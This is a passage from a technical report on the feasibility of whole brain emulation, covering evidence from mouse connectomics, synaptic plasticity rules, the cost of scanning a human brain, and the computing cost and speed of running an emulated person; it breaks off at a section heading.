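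Dalrymple thinks this is unlikely because of learning. A cell type describes what its members have in common, but a memory of a particular afternoon must lie in differences between individual synapses. He suspects that much of it lies in differences in receptor density. Synapse size might track receptor density closely enough to be used instead, but he would consider that extremely lucky. Even if Seung is right, researchers would first have to check by labeling receptors in samples from every brain area and comparing them with the synapses' shapes.

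The best evidence from a mammal comes from MICrONS, a project that recorded neural activity in a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex and then mapped its wiring. In 1979, Francis Crick had given this kind of dataset as an example of something it was no use asking for. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) report showing videos to the awake mouse while recording about 75,000 excitatory neurons, using a protein that glows when a cell is active. They then cut the same tissue into almost 28,000 sections, working in shifts around the clock for 12 days, and photographed them with five electron microscopes over about six months. Finally, they matched recorded neurons to neurons in the images.

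The results partly support the hypothesis of Seung, who co-wrote the paper. Some cell types are hard to tell apart by shape alone, but Bae and colleagues report that connectivity can separate them. A single scan captures both shape and connectivity, so a weaker version of the hypothesis may still hold. But electron microscopy hardly shows receptors, so the MICrONS data cannot establish whether neurons of one type behave alike at every synapse.

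Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, found that connected neurons responded more similarly to videos than pairs that came within 5 micrometres of each other, close enough to connect, but had not formed a synapse. This held within and between visual areas. Neurons with similar responses were also more likely to share several synapses. The study used 148 neurons whose reconstructed outgoing fibres had been corrected by hand, along with 4,811 of the cells they contacted.

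The rule is real but too weak for anyone to read a neuron's function from a scan. The reported correlation between the size of a synapse and the similarity of the two neurons' responses is 0.032, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation. (The reported significance level would fit a correlation nearer 0.12, but even that accounts for little more than 1%.) Size could still be a good guide to strength, because each neuron combines thousands of inputs and we should learn little about its response from any single one. Function therefore has to come from a model of the whole circuit, and Ding and colleagues had reliable outgoing wiring for only a small fraction of the neurons.

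The project's most accurate predictions came from a model that uses no wiring data. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching videos. They then froze its core and fitted the remaining parts to new mice. They scored predicted responses against recorded ones, with 1 being the best any model could do given the noise in the recordings. The score reached 0.65 for every new mouse with under 30 minutes of data, whereas networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed over an hour. The model also predicted responses to moving dots and other artificial patterns that were not in its training data.

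This is a very good simulation, in the report's sense of the word. Wang and colleagues also used what the model had learned about each neuron's responses to predict the neuron's anatomical type, and Ding and colleagues used it to help predict connections. Both predictions go from function to structure. Emulating a dead person's brain requires the reverse, and Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function directly from structure "an unsolved challenge". Ila Fiete, an MIT professor whom the McGovern Institute also interviewed, sees promise in early attempts that combine a connectome with machine learning. But these attempts rely on knowing roughly what a circuit is for, which is unknown for most of the brain.

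### From milliseconds to days

The functional model has to cover several kinds of change at once, and researchers understand the fast ones much better than the slow ones.

| Timescale | What changes | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages, spikes and the currents that produce them | Well-tested equations, but no agreement on how much detail each neuron needs |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken after recent use | Reasonable models, mostly from isolated tissue |
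| Minutes to hours | Lasting changes in synaptic strength | Rules that fit laboratory experiments and may fail on natural activity |
| Days to weeks | Synapses that grow or disappear, and changes in which genes are active | Only partial rules |

A common rule for the third row is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Let Δt be the time from the sending neuron's spike to the receiving neuron's spike. The strength w of the synapse then changes by

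Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if the sender fires first

Δw = −A₋ e^(−|Δt|/τ₋) if the receiver fires first

A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, and the time constants τ₊ and τ₋ are typically about 20 milliseconds. A synapse that seems to have helped cause a spike grows stronger, and one that fired after the spike grows weaker. When the two events are 100 milliseconds apart, the change is less than 1% of its maximum. The rule summarises results from stimulating pairs of cells in a dish, and it has no terms for sleep, stress or hormones, all of which affect what people remember.

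A frozen-weights model leaves out the last two rows. It might act much like the original person for a few seconds, or perhaps minutes, because ongoing activity can hold a thought in mind and the old synapses still contain old knowledge. After that it would start to lose track of the conversation. Someone in the dialogue compared it to H.M., a patient who could not form new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. The emulation would be somewhat more impaired than H.M., who could still learn new motor skills because most of his brain went on changing, while the synapses in a frozen model would all stay fixed.

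Commenters disagreed about whether a frozen researcher, emulated without plasticity, could still be useful. One of the hosts imagined emulating a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad just before the exam, and guessed that the copy would do about as well as the student. Another commenter replied that the student had done most of the learning during months of practice beforehand. A frozen copy of the physicist Edward Witten would know a lot of string theory, but it couldn't build new ideas on other new ideas, so it couldn't write Witten's next important paper. This seems right to me about research, including alignment research.

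Notes would help a little. A frozen emulation could write down its results and reread them, as the student does on scrap paper. Whether that is enough depends on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can break hard thinking into short pieces that each require only a written summary of the others. Dalrymple is very unsure about this hypothesis. He also says that any uploading process he knows of would probably produce minds that can't learn or form memories. He no longer works on uploading, partly because he doesn't think it would save the world even if plasticity were solved.

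The rules of synaptic plasticity are hard to work out because the instruments that can resolve a synapse in detail destroy it. To learn a rule, researchers need to know a synapse's state before an experience, the signals it received and its state hours later. Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy can each image a synapse only once. Researchers can compare trained animals with untrained ones, but no two animals start with the same synapses. Cells in a dish can be measured repeatedly, but they lack the brain's normal activity. The chemical context is also hard to record in a living animal. Zanichelli and colleagues report that sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of known signalling molecules that modulate neurons.

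Drugs and genetic variants suggest that an emulation built with only approximately correct rules would be a somewhat different person. Common antidepressants change how people process emotion. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, impair the formation of new memories. Some researchers have linked a one-amino-acid difference in the enzyme COMT to differences in thinking style, although the effect is small at best. Yet people who lose a good deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. These cases suggest that ordinary thinking tolerates a lot of damage, while learning, mood and personality are sensitive to small molecular changes. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might talk sensibly but drift, as if permanently on a drug. It might also enter states that no living brain can reach.

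The drugs don't isolate plasticity as cleanly as the argument requires, because benzodiazepines work by strengthening fast inhibition, which belongs in the first row of the table. The drugs are still a warning, because a modelling error, like a drug, would affect every synapse of a given kind at once. People who take antidepressants for years usually remain recognisably themselves, which is somewhat reassuring. But the case for emulated researchers depends on their keeping the original's judgement and values through long stretches of work, and slow drift in either would be hard to notice in a short test.

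### Byrnes's eight examples

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies what particular brain circuits do, doubts that anyone can emulate a brain without that understanding. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he contrasts two routes. In the first, builders model every kind of neuron and synapse, connect the models according to a scan, and hope that a mind results. In the second, they work out the brain's learning algorithms, write them as ordinary readable code, and use the scan to fill in one person's knowledge and desires. He thinks the first would be safer, because an unreadable copy is hard to modify into something dangerous, but he doesn't expect it to work.

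One of his examples is breastfeeding. While young animals suckle, oxytocin neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire in synchronised bursts every few minutes, and each burst makes milk flow by releasing a pulse of oxytocin into the blood. The physiologist Gareth Leng and others wanted to know how the cells coordinate, since neither synapses nor electrical junctions link them. By Leng's account, the explanation came twenty years after the experiments that first raised the question. In his group's 2008 model, the cells release oxytocin and a second chemical from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and these chemicals drift to neighbouring cells.

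A builder who copied every synapse between those neurons would therefore miss the mechanism that synchronises them. Someone who knew what the cells were for could write a line of code that releases a pulse every few minutes during suckling. The cells were also unusually easy to study, and Leng's colleagues knew what behaviour the model had to produce. Builders would have neither advantage for most of the brain.

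His second example concerns food poisoning. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating a new food will avoid that food, but not if the gap is a few minutes or a few days. The spike-timing rule above can't explain this, because its effect lasts well under a second. Byrnes cites a 2015 study by Adaikkan and Rosenblum, who found two molecular changes in the insular cortex that begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. Presumably, nausea acts on neurons that are still in this altered state.

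A laboratory that tried to work out such a neuron's rule from ten-minute recordings would see the same input produce different changes on different days, depending on a meal that nobody recorded, and the data would look like noise. An emulated researcher could manage without taste aversions. But Byrnes suspects that something similar makes an idea easier to use if a person was thinking about it three hours ago than if they last thought about it yesterday, which would matter a lot for research. He vaguely remembers a paper on this but couldn't find it, so it is speculation for now.

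Researchers have struggled for decades to model the small nervous systems in two of the other examples, the worm's and a pair of simple circuits in crustaceans and frogs. Another example is an unusual structure in the thalamus where three neurons meet at a synapse and one of them sends signals through a dendrite. The remaining three involve slow changes inside cells. Neurons can store information by changing which genes are active, and glia in the brain's daily clock do something similar over hours. One large class of receptors sets off chains of reactions that can alter almost anything about a cell, over almost any period.

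Byrnes concludes that the brain may have about as many kinds of odd component as kinds of circuit, in which case avoiding the circuits saves no work. He estimates that there are at most a few thousand kinds of circuit, since humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes to specify the whole body. But the same genes also have to specify the components, so the number of kinds of component is limited too. Studying a few thousand of them would still be a very large research programme.

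The best reply comes from the economist Robin Hanson, whom Byrnes quotes. Hanson argues that evolution designed brains to process signals reliably. If every chemical fluctuation in a cell disturbed its signals, thinking would be impossible, so the few variables that carry signals should be fairly well insulated from the many that don't. He points to artificial ears and eyes, which work without copying most of the biology they replace. This is a good reason to expect that a manageable set of variables exists, but it doesn't identify them, and Byrnes's examples suggest that some are slow and chemical. The artificial ear is weaker evidence than it looks, because its users' brains take months to learn to interpret its crude signal, and nobody can yet model that learning.

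A commenter who had worked on "lo-fi uploading" at the 2023 workshop suggested skipping the proteins. Researchers would record everything a mouse senses and does, then train a neural network until it behaves like the mouse. Wang and colleagues' model of visual cortex shows that this approach can work surprisingly well for brief responses to images. Applied to a person, it would again risk producing a good imitation that fails in unfamiliar situations.

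Builders who work from the bottom up need a way to discover that something is missing before they scan anyone. Dalrymple suggests practising on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. A thin organoid is transparent, so researchers could record all its activity, then slice it, scan it and check whether a model built from the scan reproduces the recording. Sandberg worried that if the model disagrees with the recording, the team won't be able to tell whether the fault lies in the software, the scan, the recording or a process nobody has thought of. With so many adjustable parameters, they might tune a bad model until it fits. An organoid also has no behaviour and no memories of a life, so even if the model passed every test, researchers still might not know whether the method would preserve a person's behaviour and memories.

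## Engineering estimates: scanning a human brain

Even if physiologists settled which molecules an emulation needs, someone would still have to map them in a real human brain, along with the route of every nerve fibre. To show individual synapses, a microscope must separate details about 15 nanometres apart throughout an organ of more than a litre. No laboratory has done this even for a mouse brain, which is about 2,400 times smaller. But the steps are familiar, and researchers have timed many of them on small samples, so most of the estimating consists of scaling up those measurements.

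### From tissue to wiring diagram

Brain tissue begins to break down within minutes of losing its blood supply, so technicians pump a fixative, usually an aldehyde, through the blood vessels. The fixative locks the tissue's structure in place by bonding neighbouring proteins together. Soaking a whole brain works badly because the fixative seeps in too slowly to preserve the middle. Strong fixation preserves the tissue's shapes well, but it can limit later antibody labelling by hiding the proteins that the antibodies have to find.

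For electron microscopy, technicians then stain the tissue with heavy metals to make its membranes visible. Next, they set it in resin and slice it. No one has yet solved even the staining step for large brains. A Harvard-led team that hopes to scale up to the mouse lists whole-brain staining among the advances it still needs, according to NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*.

Expansion microscopy uses a gel that swells in water. Technicians cut the brain into blocks, soak each block in the gel, soften the tissue and add water. The proteins move apart but keep their arrangement, so an ordinary light microscope can resolve them. At 16-fold expansion, a one-millimetre cube becomes a 1.6-centimetre cube, and a human brain would fill about five cubic metres. The technicians add fluorescent antibodies that stick to chosen proteins, photograph the block, wash the antibodies out and repeat with new ones.

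After software aligns the images and traces the neurons, proofreaders look for places where it has mistakenly split one neuron into several or merged several into one.

### Electrons, light and X-rays

| Method | Finest detail | Speed shown so far | Chemical information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | Enough to trace every fibre | One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with five microscopes in about six months | Very little |
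| LICONN (expansion, standard microscope) | 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth | 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours | Proteins that antibodies can label |
| ExA-SPIM (expansion, fast microscope) | 250 nm across, 750 nm in depth | A whole mouse brain in 24 hours per colour | The same in principle |
| X-ray ptychography | Under 40 nm | Specimens tens of micrometres wide | Very little |

The figures for the two expansion methods come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The first row describes MICrONS, the mouse project from the previous section, whose five microscopes each covered about 0.4 cubic millimetres a year. LICONN, which Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025, would cover about 1.3 on a standard light microscope, so light microscopy is already competitive on speed.

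The bigger advantage of light microscopy is that it can identify more proteins in the same tissue. Electron microscopists can tag only one or two proteins in each section, whereas one expansion method, multiExR, showed more than 20 in the same piece of mouse brain through repeated staining. Each extra round of staining takes time, and the team must align the new images with the old ones to within tens of nanometres.

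X-rays go through thick tissue, so a laboratory could skip most of the slicing, but X-ray images contain little chemical information. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple explains that many dyes respond to different colours of visible light, but few atoms could serve as distinct X-ray labels. The X-ray source, a particle accelerator called a synchrotron, also produces only one wavelength at a time.

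Dalrymple estimated that an X-ray scan of a human brain would cost $3 billion, using 300 beamlines for ten years. This assumes that engineers will make the beamlines ten times faster. It also assumes that people building an emulation can infer a synapse's receptors from its shape, which he doubts.

### What a mouse would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost and time needed to produce a full mouse connectome. Schons reports the main figures in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years.

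The 20-microscope scan has been proposed but not carried out. At the speed of MICrONS, scanning a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 1,250 microscope-years. Wellcome's plan allows about 100, so it assumes microscopes roughly twelve times faster. That is plausible, because newer instruments scan with dozens of beams at once. Zanichelli and colleagues think that finishing in five years would require 40 to 50 microscopes with 91 beams each.

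Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, supplies the middle item in Wellcome's budget, $800 million for aligning the images and tracing neurons by software. He also puts proofreading at more than 95% of the total. The numbers he quotes imply a share between 86% and 95%, but even then, faster microscopes alone would hardly change the price.

Payne works for E11 Bio, a non-profit that is trying to remove the proofreading. It predicts a mouse connectome in five years at a hundredth of the cost. Schons found the idea of brain emulation absurd when he first saw Wellcome's figures, but he too now considers $100 million and five years plausible.

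The $100 million target can be reconstructed from Payne's claims. He expects light microscopes to cut the cost of imaging to a tenth, or $30 million, and better software to cut the cost of tracing neurons by a factor of 10 to 100, to $8–80 million. Together these come to $38–110 million, so the target requires nearly eliminating human proofreading.

### Teaching software to proofread

A large share of the MICrONS effort went into proofreading. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) point out in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* that comprehensively tracing only about 1,500 of its neurons took years and over a million manual corrections, or roughly 700 per neuron.

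Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex in 2024, and their expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. The fly map took 33 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron. At 3.5 hours each, correcting the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, a year's work for 150 million people. This estimate is probably too low, because many fibres leave a one-millimetre sample, and the reviewers didn't have to follow them to the end.

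E11 Bio addresses this by labelling neurons before the animal dies. Its researchers designed 18 variants of a fluorescent protein, each with a tag that a different antibody binds, and put the gene for each variant into a virus. They injected a mixture of these viruses into the brain of a living mouse. Several viruses infected each neuron at random, so each neuron filled with a random subset of the 18 proteins. The 2¹⁸ − 1, or 262,143, possible subsets serve as barcodes.

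Payne and colleagues scanned a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of hippocampus and could read these barcodes from the images. About 80% of the cells had a barcode that was unique within the sample. The software used the barcodes first to tell neighbouring neurons apart and then to rejoin fragments of the same neuron, even where tissue was missing between them. These two steps let it trace neurons eight times further before making a mistake.

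This is a good result for a pilot study, but the comparison was with single-colour light images of the same labelled neurons. It doesn't show that barcodes are eight times better than electron microscopy, or that they help with neurons the viruses missed.

The number of barcodes is unlikely to be the obstacle in a larger brain. If N barcodes are equally likely and a brain has n neurons, the share of neurons with a barcode of their own is about

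e^(−n/N)

Giving 99% of human neurons a unique barcode would require about 8.6 trillion possible barcodes. That takes only 43 proteins, because each added protein doubles the number of possible combinations. Real barcodes aren't equally likely, so a few more proteins might be necessary. On the other hand, a neuron's barcode mainly needs to differ from those of nearby neurons.

Delivery is a much bigger problem. For a human scan, doctors would have to infect nearly every neuron of a living volunteer and wait for the cells to fill with foreign proteins. Nobody knows how that would affect the mind they hoped to copy. The method also can't be used on a brain that is already preserved. A rival technique, Connectome-seq, tags neurons with RNA and finds connected pairs by sequencing, which could avoid imaging. But Connectome-seq also depends on tags inside the neurons, and it doesn't record their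 shapes. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* reports that it has mapped only a little over 1,000 mouse neurons.

Google's PATHFINDER needs no labels, so it would suit a human brain better. It assesses which of the fragments produced by the tracing software would form a plausible neuron if joined. According to Schons, it can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour with very high accuracy. If that means an hour of one person's time, proofreading a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours. At $20 an hour, this would cost about $150 million, which is more than Schons's budget but far less than Wellcome's $7 billion.

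The same rate, though perhaps 17 times better than the rate in Shapson-Coe's sample, would still be hopeless for a human brain. It implies 18 billion hours of work, or about $360 billion at $20 an hour. Proofreading would have to become roughly another hundred times cheaper before it stopped dominating the budget. That may well happen, because better AI helps proofreading more directly than it helps any other part of the pipeline. Nobody knows how many leftover errors an emulation could tolerate.

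### Has anyone started on the mouse?

As of early October 2026, apparently no one has scanned a whole mouse brain at the resolution that synapses require. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director* lists a complete mouse wiring diagram among the goals of CONNECTS, a $150 million American programme launched in 2023. But the programme's two largest electron microscopy efforts each aim for only about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% of the brain.

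One is the Harvard-led project, which covers the hippocampus and surrounding areas. Its grant runs to August 2028, according to NIH. Zanichelli and colleagues report that changes in NIH's priorities seem to have disrupted its funding in early 2025, although the work appears to be continuing without that money. The other project belongs to the Allen Institute in Seattle. It will also image a whole hemisphere, according to the institute's *projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque*, but at 120 nanometres, which is too coarse to trace everything.

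In September 2026, WAMC's *University of Vermont receives federal grant for advanced brain imaging research* (2026) reported a five-year, $19 million grant to a team led by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the FlyWire map. Bock could have attempted a mouse connectome, but The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that he plans to image smaller samples for biologists who lack the equipment rather than look for another "Mount Everest". *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) lists the first mouse connectome among ideas for funders with $100 million or more to spend.

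Forrest Collman, who worked on MICrONS at the Allen Institute, said in April 2025 that mapping a whole mouse brain was not yet feasible, but he hoped it would be in three or four years, according to KION. He told The New York Times (2025) about mapping a human brain that "we are not going there anytime soon".

### Two prices for a human brain

During the 2023 dialogue, Dalrymple worked out the cost of scanning a human brain by expansion microscopy. He took the volume of the whole central nervous system, swelled it 11-fold in each direction, and assumed that one microscope covers 10,000 cubic micrometres of swollen tissue a second:

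1,400 cm³ × 11³ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁸ µm³ of swollen tissue

1.9 × 10¹⁸ µm³ ÷ 10⁴ µm³ per second ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 6 million microscope-years

6 million microscope-years ÷ 10 years = 600,000 microscopes

600,000 × $200,000 = $120 billion

The price covers only the microscopes. Someone in the dialogue pointed out that mass production would make them cheaper. If each doubling of output cut the price by 20%, the last of 600,000 microscopes would cost 1.4% as much as the first. However, $200,000 is the price of an instrument that companies already sell, so some of those doublings have already happened and the price would fall by less than this.

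A more recent way of doing the sum starts from LICONN's measured speed and then assumes a much faster microscope. ExA-SPIM records 946 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, and LICONN's microscope recorded 17 million:

0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours ≈ 1.35 mm³ per microscope-year

1,200,000 mm³ ÷ 1.35 ≈ 900,000 microscope-years

900,000 ÷ (946 ÷ 17) ≈ 16,000 microscope-years

16,000 microscopes for one year × $250,000 = $4 billion

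The two estimates differ about 370-fold in microscope-years. Brain volume explains little of this, since 1,400 cubic centimetres is only 1.17 times 1,200. The rest comes from imaging speed, since Dalrymple's microscope covers the equivalent of 0.24 cubic millimetres of unswollen tissue a year and the fast one covers 75, a ratio of about 316. LICONN's standard microscope accounts for a factor of almost six, and the assumed switch to fast optics accounts for the remaining factor of 56.

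The dollar totals understate the gap, because Dalrymple allowed ten years for the scan and the cheaper estimate allows one. Over ten years, the scan would require 1,600 of the fast microscopes, which would cost $400 million in total, if the microscopes lasted that long.

Nobody has demonstrated the factor of 56. ExA-SPIM reached its 250 nanometres with tissue expanded fourfold. For LICONN's 16-fold samples under the same optics, simple division gives about 60 nanometres across and 190 in depth, which is three to four times too coarse in every direction. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a new lens that should eventually reach 50 to 150 nanometres across, which is closer but still not enough. Sharper lenses usually image a smaller area at once, so scanning would probably lose some of its speed.

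The images may also be too dim, because expanding tissue 16-fold in each direction spreads the dye through 4,096 times the volume, and a faster camera has less time to collect light from each point.

The $4 billion estimate also assumes a single pass. PRISM needed seven rounds of staining to show its 18 barcode proteins and 5 synaptic ones. If a human scan needed seven full passes, it would take 112,000 microscope-years, and finishing in a year would cost $28 billion. Whether it needs one pass or seven depends on which proteins matter, so uncertainty about physiology makes the cost uncertain too.

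Electron microscopy looks worse. Multiplying Wellcome's mouse figures by 2,400 gives 240,000 microscope-years, $480–720 billion for imaging and at least $17 trillion for proofreading.

### A million blocks and one chance

Handling the tissue would be laborious but possible. A human brain would yield about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. If each took an hour and a half of hands-on work, 900 people could process them in a year.

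Putting the blocks back together is harder. The team that mapped the male fly's connectome cut the fly's nervous system into just 66 pieces, according to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The pieces didn't quite meet when the computer reassembled them. Michal Januszewski of Google says in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that his team used a generative model to make the tissue look seamless. That is reasonable for a fly, but in a human brain, long fibres would cross seams repeatedly, and a wrong guess at any seam could connect a neuron to the wrong partner. Payne and colleagues say nobody has yet traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions.

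Scanning a mouse brain at 10 nanometres would produce about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of data, and Payne estimates that storing the raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. A human brain would produce 2,400 times as much data. One compression method shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without impairing tracing, which might reduce the storage cost for a human brain to around $20 billion. Payne would prefer to process images as they arrive and keep only the results.

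That saving is riskier with a human brain than with a mouse brain. If a team finds afterwards that it stained for the wrong proteins, or that the images were too coarse in one region, it can scan another mouse. Scanning destroys the brain, so with a particular person the team would have only the stored images to go back to, and those can't show a protein that nobody labelled. A careful team would therefore want to scan several whole mouse brains, and check that the resulting models behave like mice, before accepting a human volunteer.

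## Engineering estimates: running an emulated person

A team pays for a scan once, but running an emulated person costs money for as long as the emulation continues. The running cost depends on how many chips the model needs, and therefore on how much biological detail it includes. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for emulating a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the requirements "radically uncertain", so they worked out two reference cases.

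### Two reference models

The simpler case uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, like those in Shiu and colleagues' fly model, with synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The more detailed case divides each neuron into five connected compartments, so that input to one branch can affect the rest of the cell. Each compartment follows the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how ion channels open and close. Synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which each has a stock of transmitter that runs down with use and recovers soon afterwards. Both cases leave out glia, neuromodulators and long-term plasticity, so even the detailed one has frozen weights.

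*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo by a writer who posts as djbinder, gives the most complete cost estimate, starting from the detailed case. Anthropic's AI model Claude helped a lot with the memo and wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations, so the key steps are worth checking.

The memo puts the detailed model at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in real time, a total that djbinder takes from the datasets behind the 2025 report. It is easy to rebuild:

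neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶ operations a second ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷

synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ operations a second ≈ 1.36 × 10¹⁹

The neuron figure works out at 690 operations per compartment per millisecond, which is reasonable because Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of a few hundred to well over a thousand for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons. The synapse figure works out at eight operations every 0.1 milliseconds, which is plausible for a model with three changing quantities. But synapses account for 98% of the total, and according to the 2025 report, researchers have studied how much computation synapse models need much less than they have for neuron models.

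Simplifying the neurons would therefore save at most 2%. Even if each synapse needed only one operation per update, the synapses alone would require 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

### Why memory is the limit

These estimates use the Nvidia H100 AI chip as their unit. Each chip can do about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second, so 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second would take about 209,000 chips. Nvidia advertises much higher speeds, but those come from tensor cores, circuits that multiply dense grids of numbers. An emulation couldn't use them because the brain's connections are too sparse and irregular.

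This matters for one of the 2025 report's more hopeful comparisons. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that a human emulation would be within reach of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, which has a theoretical peak of over 10²⁰ operations a second. That peak assumes the use of tensor cores. Without them, and with numbers stored at half the usual precision to double the speed, the cluster would reach about 1.3 × 10¹⁹, just short of what the model needs even if no chip had to wait for data.

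In practice the chips would wait most of the time. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, all 170 trillion fill 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A program that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second has to read all of that 10,000 times a second:

1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 16 bytes × 10,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second

An H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so this would take nine million chips. djbinder assumes that clever data handling would reduce the number to between 400,000 and a million.

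Waiting for better chips helps less than the growth in processing speed suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory read speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, these rates compound to gains of about 243-fold in processing speed, tenfold in memory speed and fivefold in link speed.

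Better software helps more. Most neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so more than 99.9% of those synapse updates compute that nothing has happened. An event-driven program ignores a synapse until a spike arrives. Between spikes, each of the synapse's quantities drifts back towards its resting value along a known curve, so its distance from rest after a gap of Δt is

x = x₀ e^(−Δt/τ)

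where x₀ is the distance just after the last spike and τ sets how fast it fades. The program can jump straight to the answer, and the whole update takes about 100 operations. At one spike a second, a synapse then needs 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

The total saving is much smaller than 800-fold because the Hodgkin–Huxley neurons change continuously and still need an update every 0.1 milliseconds. Those updates take 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which limits the total saving to about 47-fold. djbinder expects a 10- to 50-fold saving, which exceeds that limit only at the very top of the range. The 2025 report's claim that event-driven synapses save "several orders of magnitude" in the detailed case is too high for a human brain.

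### From petabytes to dollars

An event-driven program rarely reads idle synapses but still has to store them, so chip memory sets the size of the machine. To let the emulated person learn, djbinder adds long-term plasticity, which roughly doubles the memory for each synapse and brings the total to about 5 petabytes. This assumes that fairly simple plasticity rules are enough, and nobody knows the rules yet. Storing some numbers at half precision reduces the total to about 3.5 petabytes.

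He then considers pruning, which means deleting the weakest synapses. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the number of chips follows by division. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, his three cases are:

| Case | Memory | Chips by division | djbinder's rounded figure | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Moderate pruning | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | 20,000 | $40,000 |
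| Heavy pruning | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | 10,000 | $20,000 |

At the central estimate of $40,000 an hour, a year of continuous running would cost about $350 million. The memo's estimate for an hour of a senior knowledge worker's time is about $200.

The rounding is harmless, but the pruning is risky because nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works properly after losing half its synapses. Deleting parts of a brain also seems to conflict with the aim of copying someone faithfully. Until someone tests this, $80,000 is the safer figure.

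But renting may be an expensive way to get the memory. The American supercomputer El Capitan has more than 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for the unpruned model, and Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for such machines. Spread over five years, that is about $14,000 an hour before electricity and staff. In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute also expected a human emulation to need something like "an entire data center". The article is about the 2025 report and quotes one of its writers, so it isn't an independent check.

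All these figures exclude the resources needed to fit the model to the scan and to recordings before it runs. The 2025 report doesn't estimate those resources because they vary too much between methods.

### How fast could an emulated person run?

Doing years of research in months would require running the emulation faster than real time, and the brain's structure makes that difficult. Each step of the simulation depends on the one before, so all the chips must finish a step and exchange spikes before they start the next. A step covers 100 microseconds of brain time, so to run N times faster than real time, the machine must finish each step in 100/N microseconds.

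With 20,000 chips, each one handles 4.3 million neurons. Each neuron takes 345 operations per step, so at the half-precision speed of 130 trillion operations a second, a chip needs about 11 microseconds per step to update its neurons. Running at five times real time allows 20 microseconds per step, which leaves 9 for synapses and communication. Running at ten times real time allows only 10, which is too little for the neurons alone. djbinder therefore estimates a ceiling of about five times real time.

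Fivefold speed looks too high an estimate for 20,000 chips. According to the memo's appendix, neurons near their firing threshold need more than half precision. At single precision, the neurons would take 22 microseconds, which is already over the limit for fivefold speed.

Memory traffic is a bigger problem. Each time a spike reaches a synapse, the chip reads and rewrites about 64 bytes. At one spike a second, the 170 trillion synapses would generate 11 petabytes of traffic a second in real time. The 20,000 chips have a peak capacity of 60 petabytes a second, but according to the appendix, scattered reads and writes reach only 10–30% of that, or 6 to 18 petabytes. The emulation could therefore run at 0.5 to 1.7 times real time. Moderate pruning would raise this to between one and three times. Energy models of rodent cortex assume an average of four spikes a second, according to the 2025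 report, and at that rate the 20,000 chips could not keep up with real time.

More chips would raise the speed above five times real time. Doubling the number of chips halves the work for each one, and if the machine then runs twice as fast, an hour of the person's thinking costs the same as before. This stops working when communication takes up most of each step. A message's round trip between chips takes about a microsecond, and at a hundred times real time each step lasts only a microsecond. A vastly larger machine might reach speeds in the low tens of times real time, but a thousandfold speed-up would require a different kind of hardware or a much simpler model.

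### The largest simulations so far

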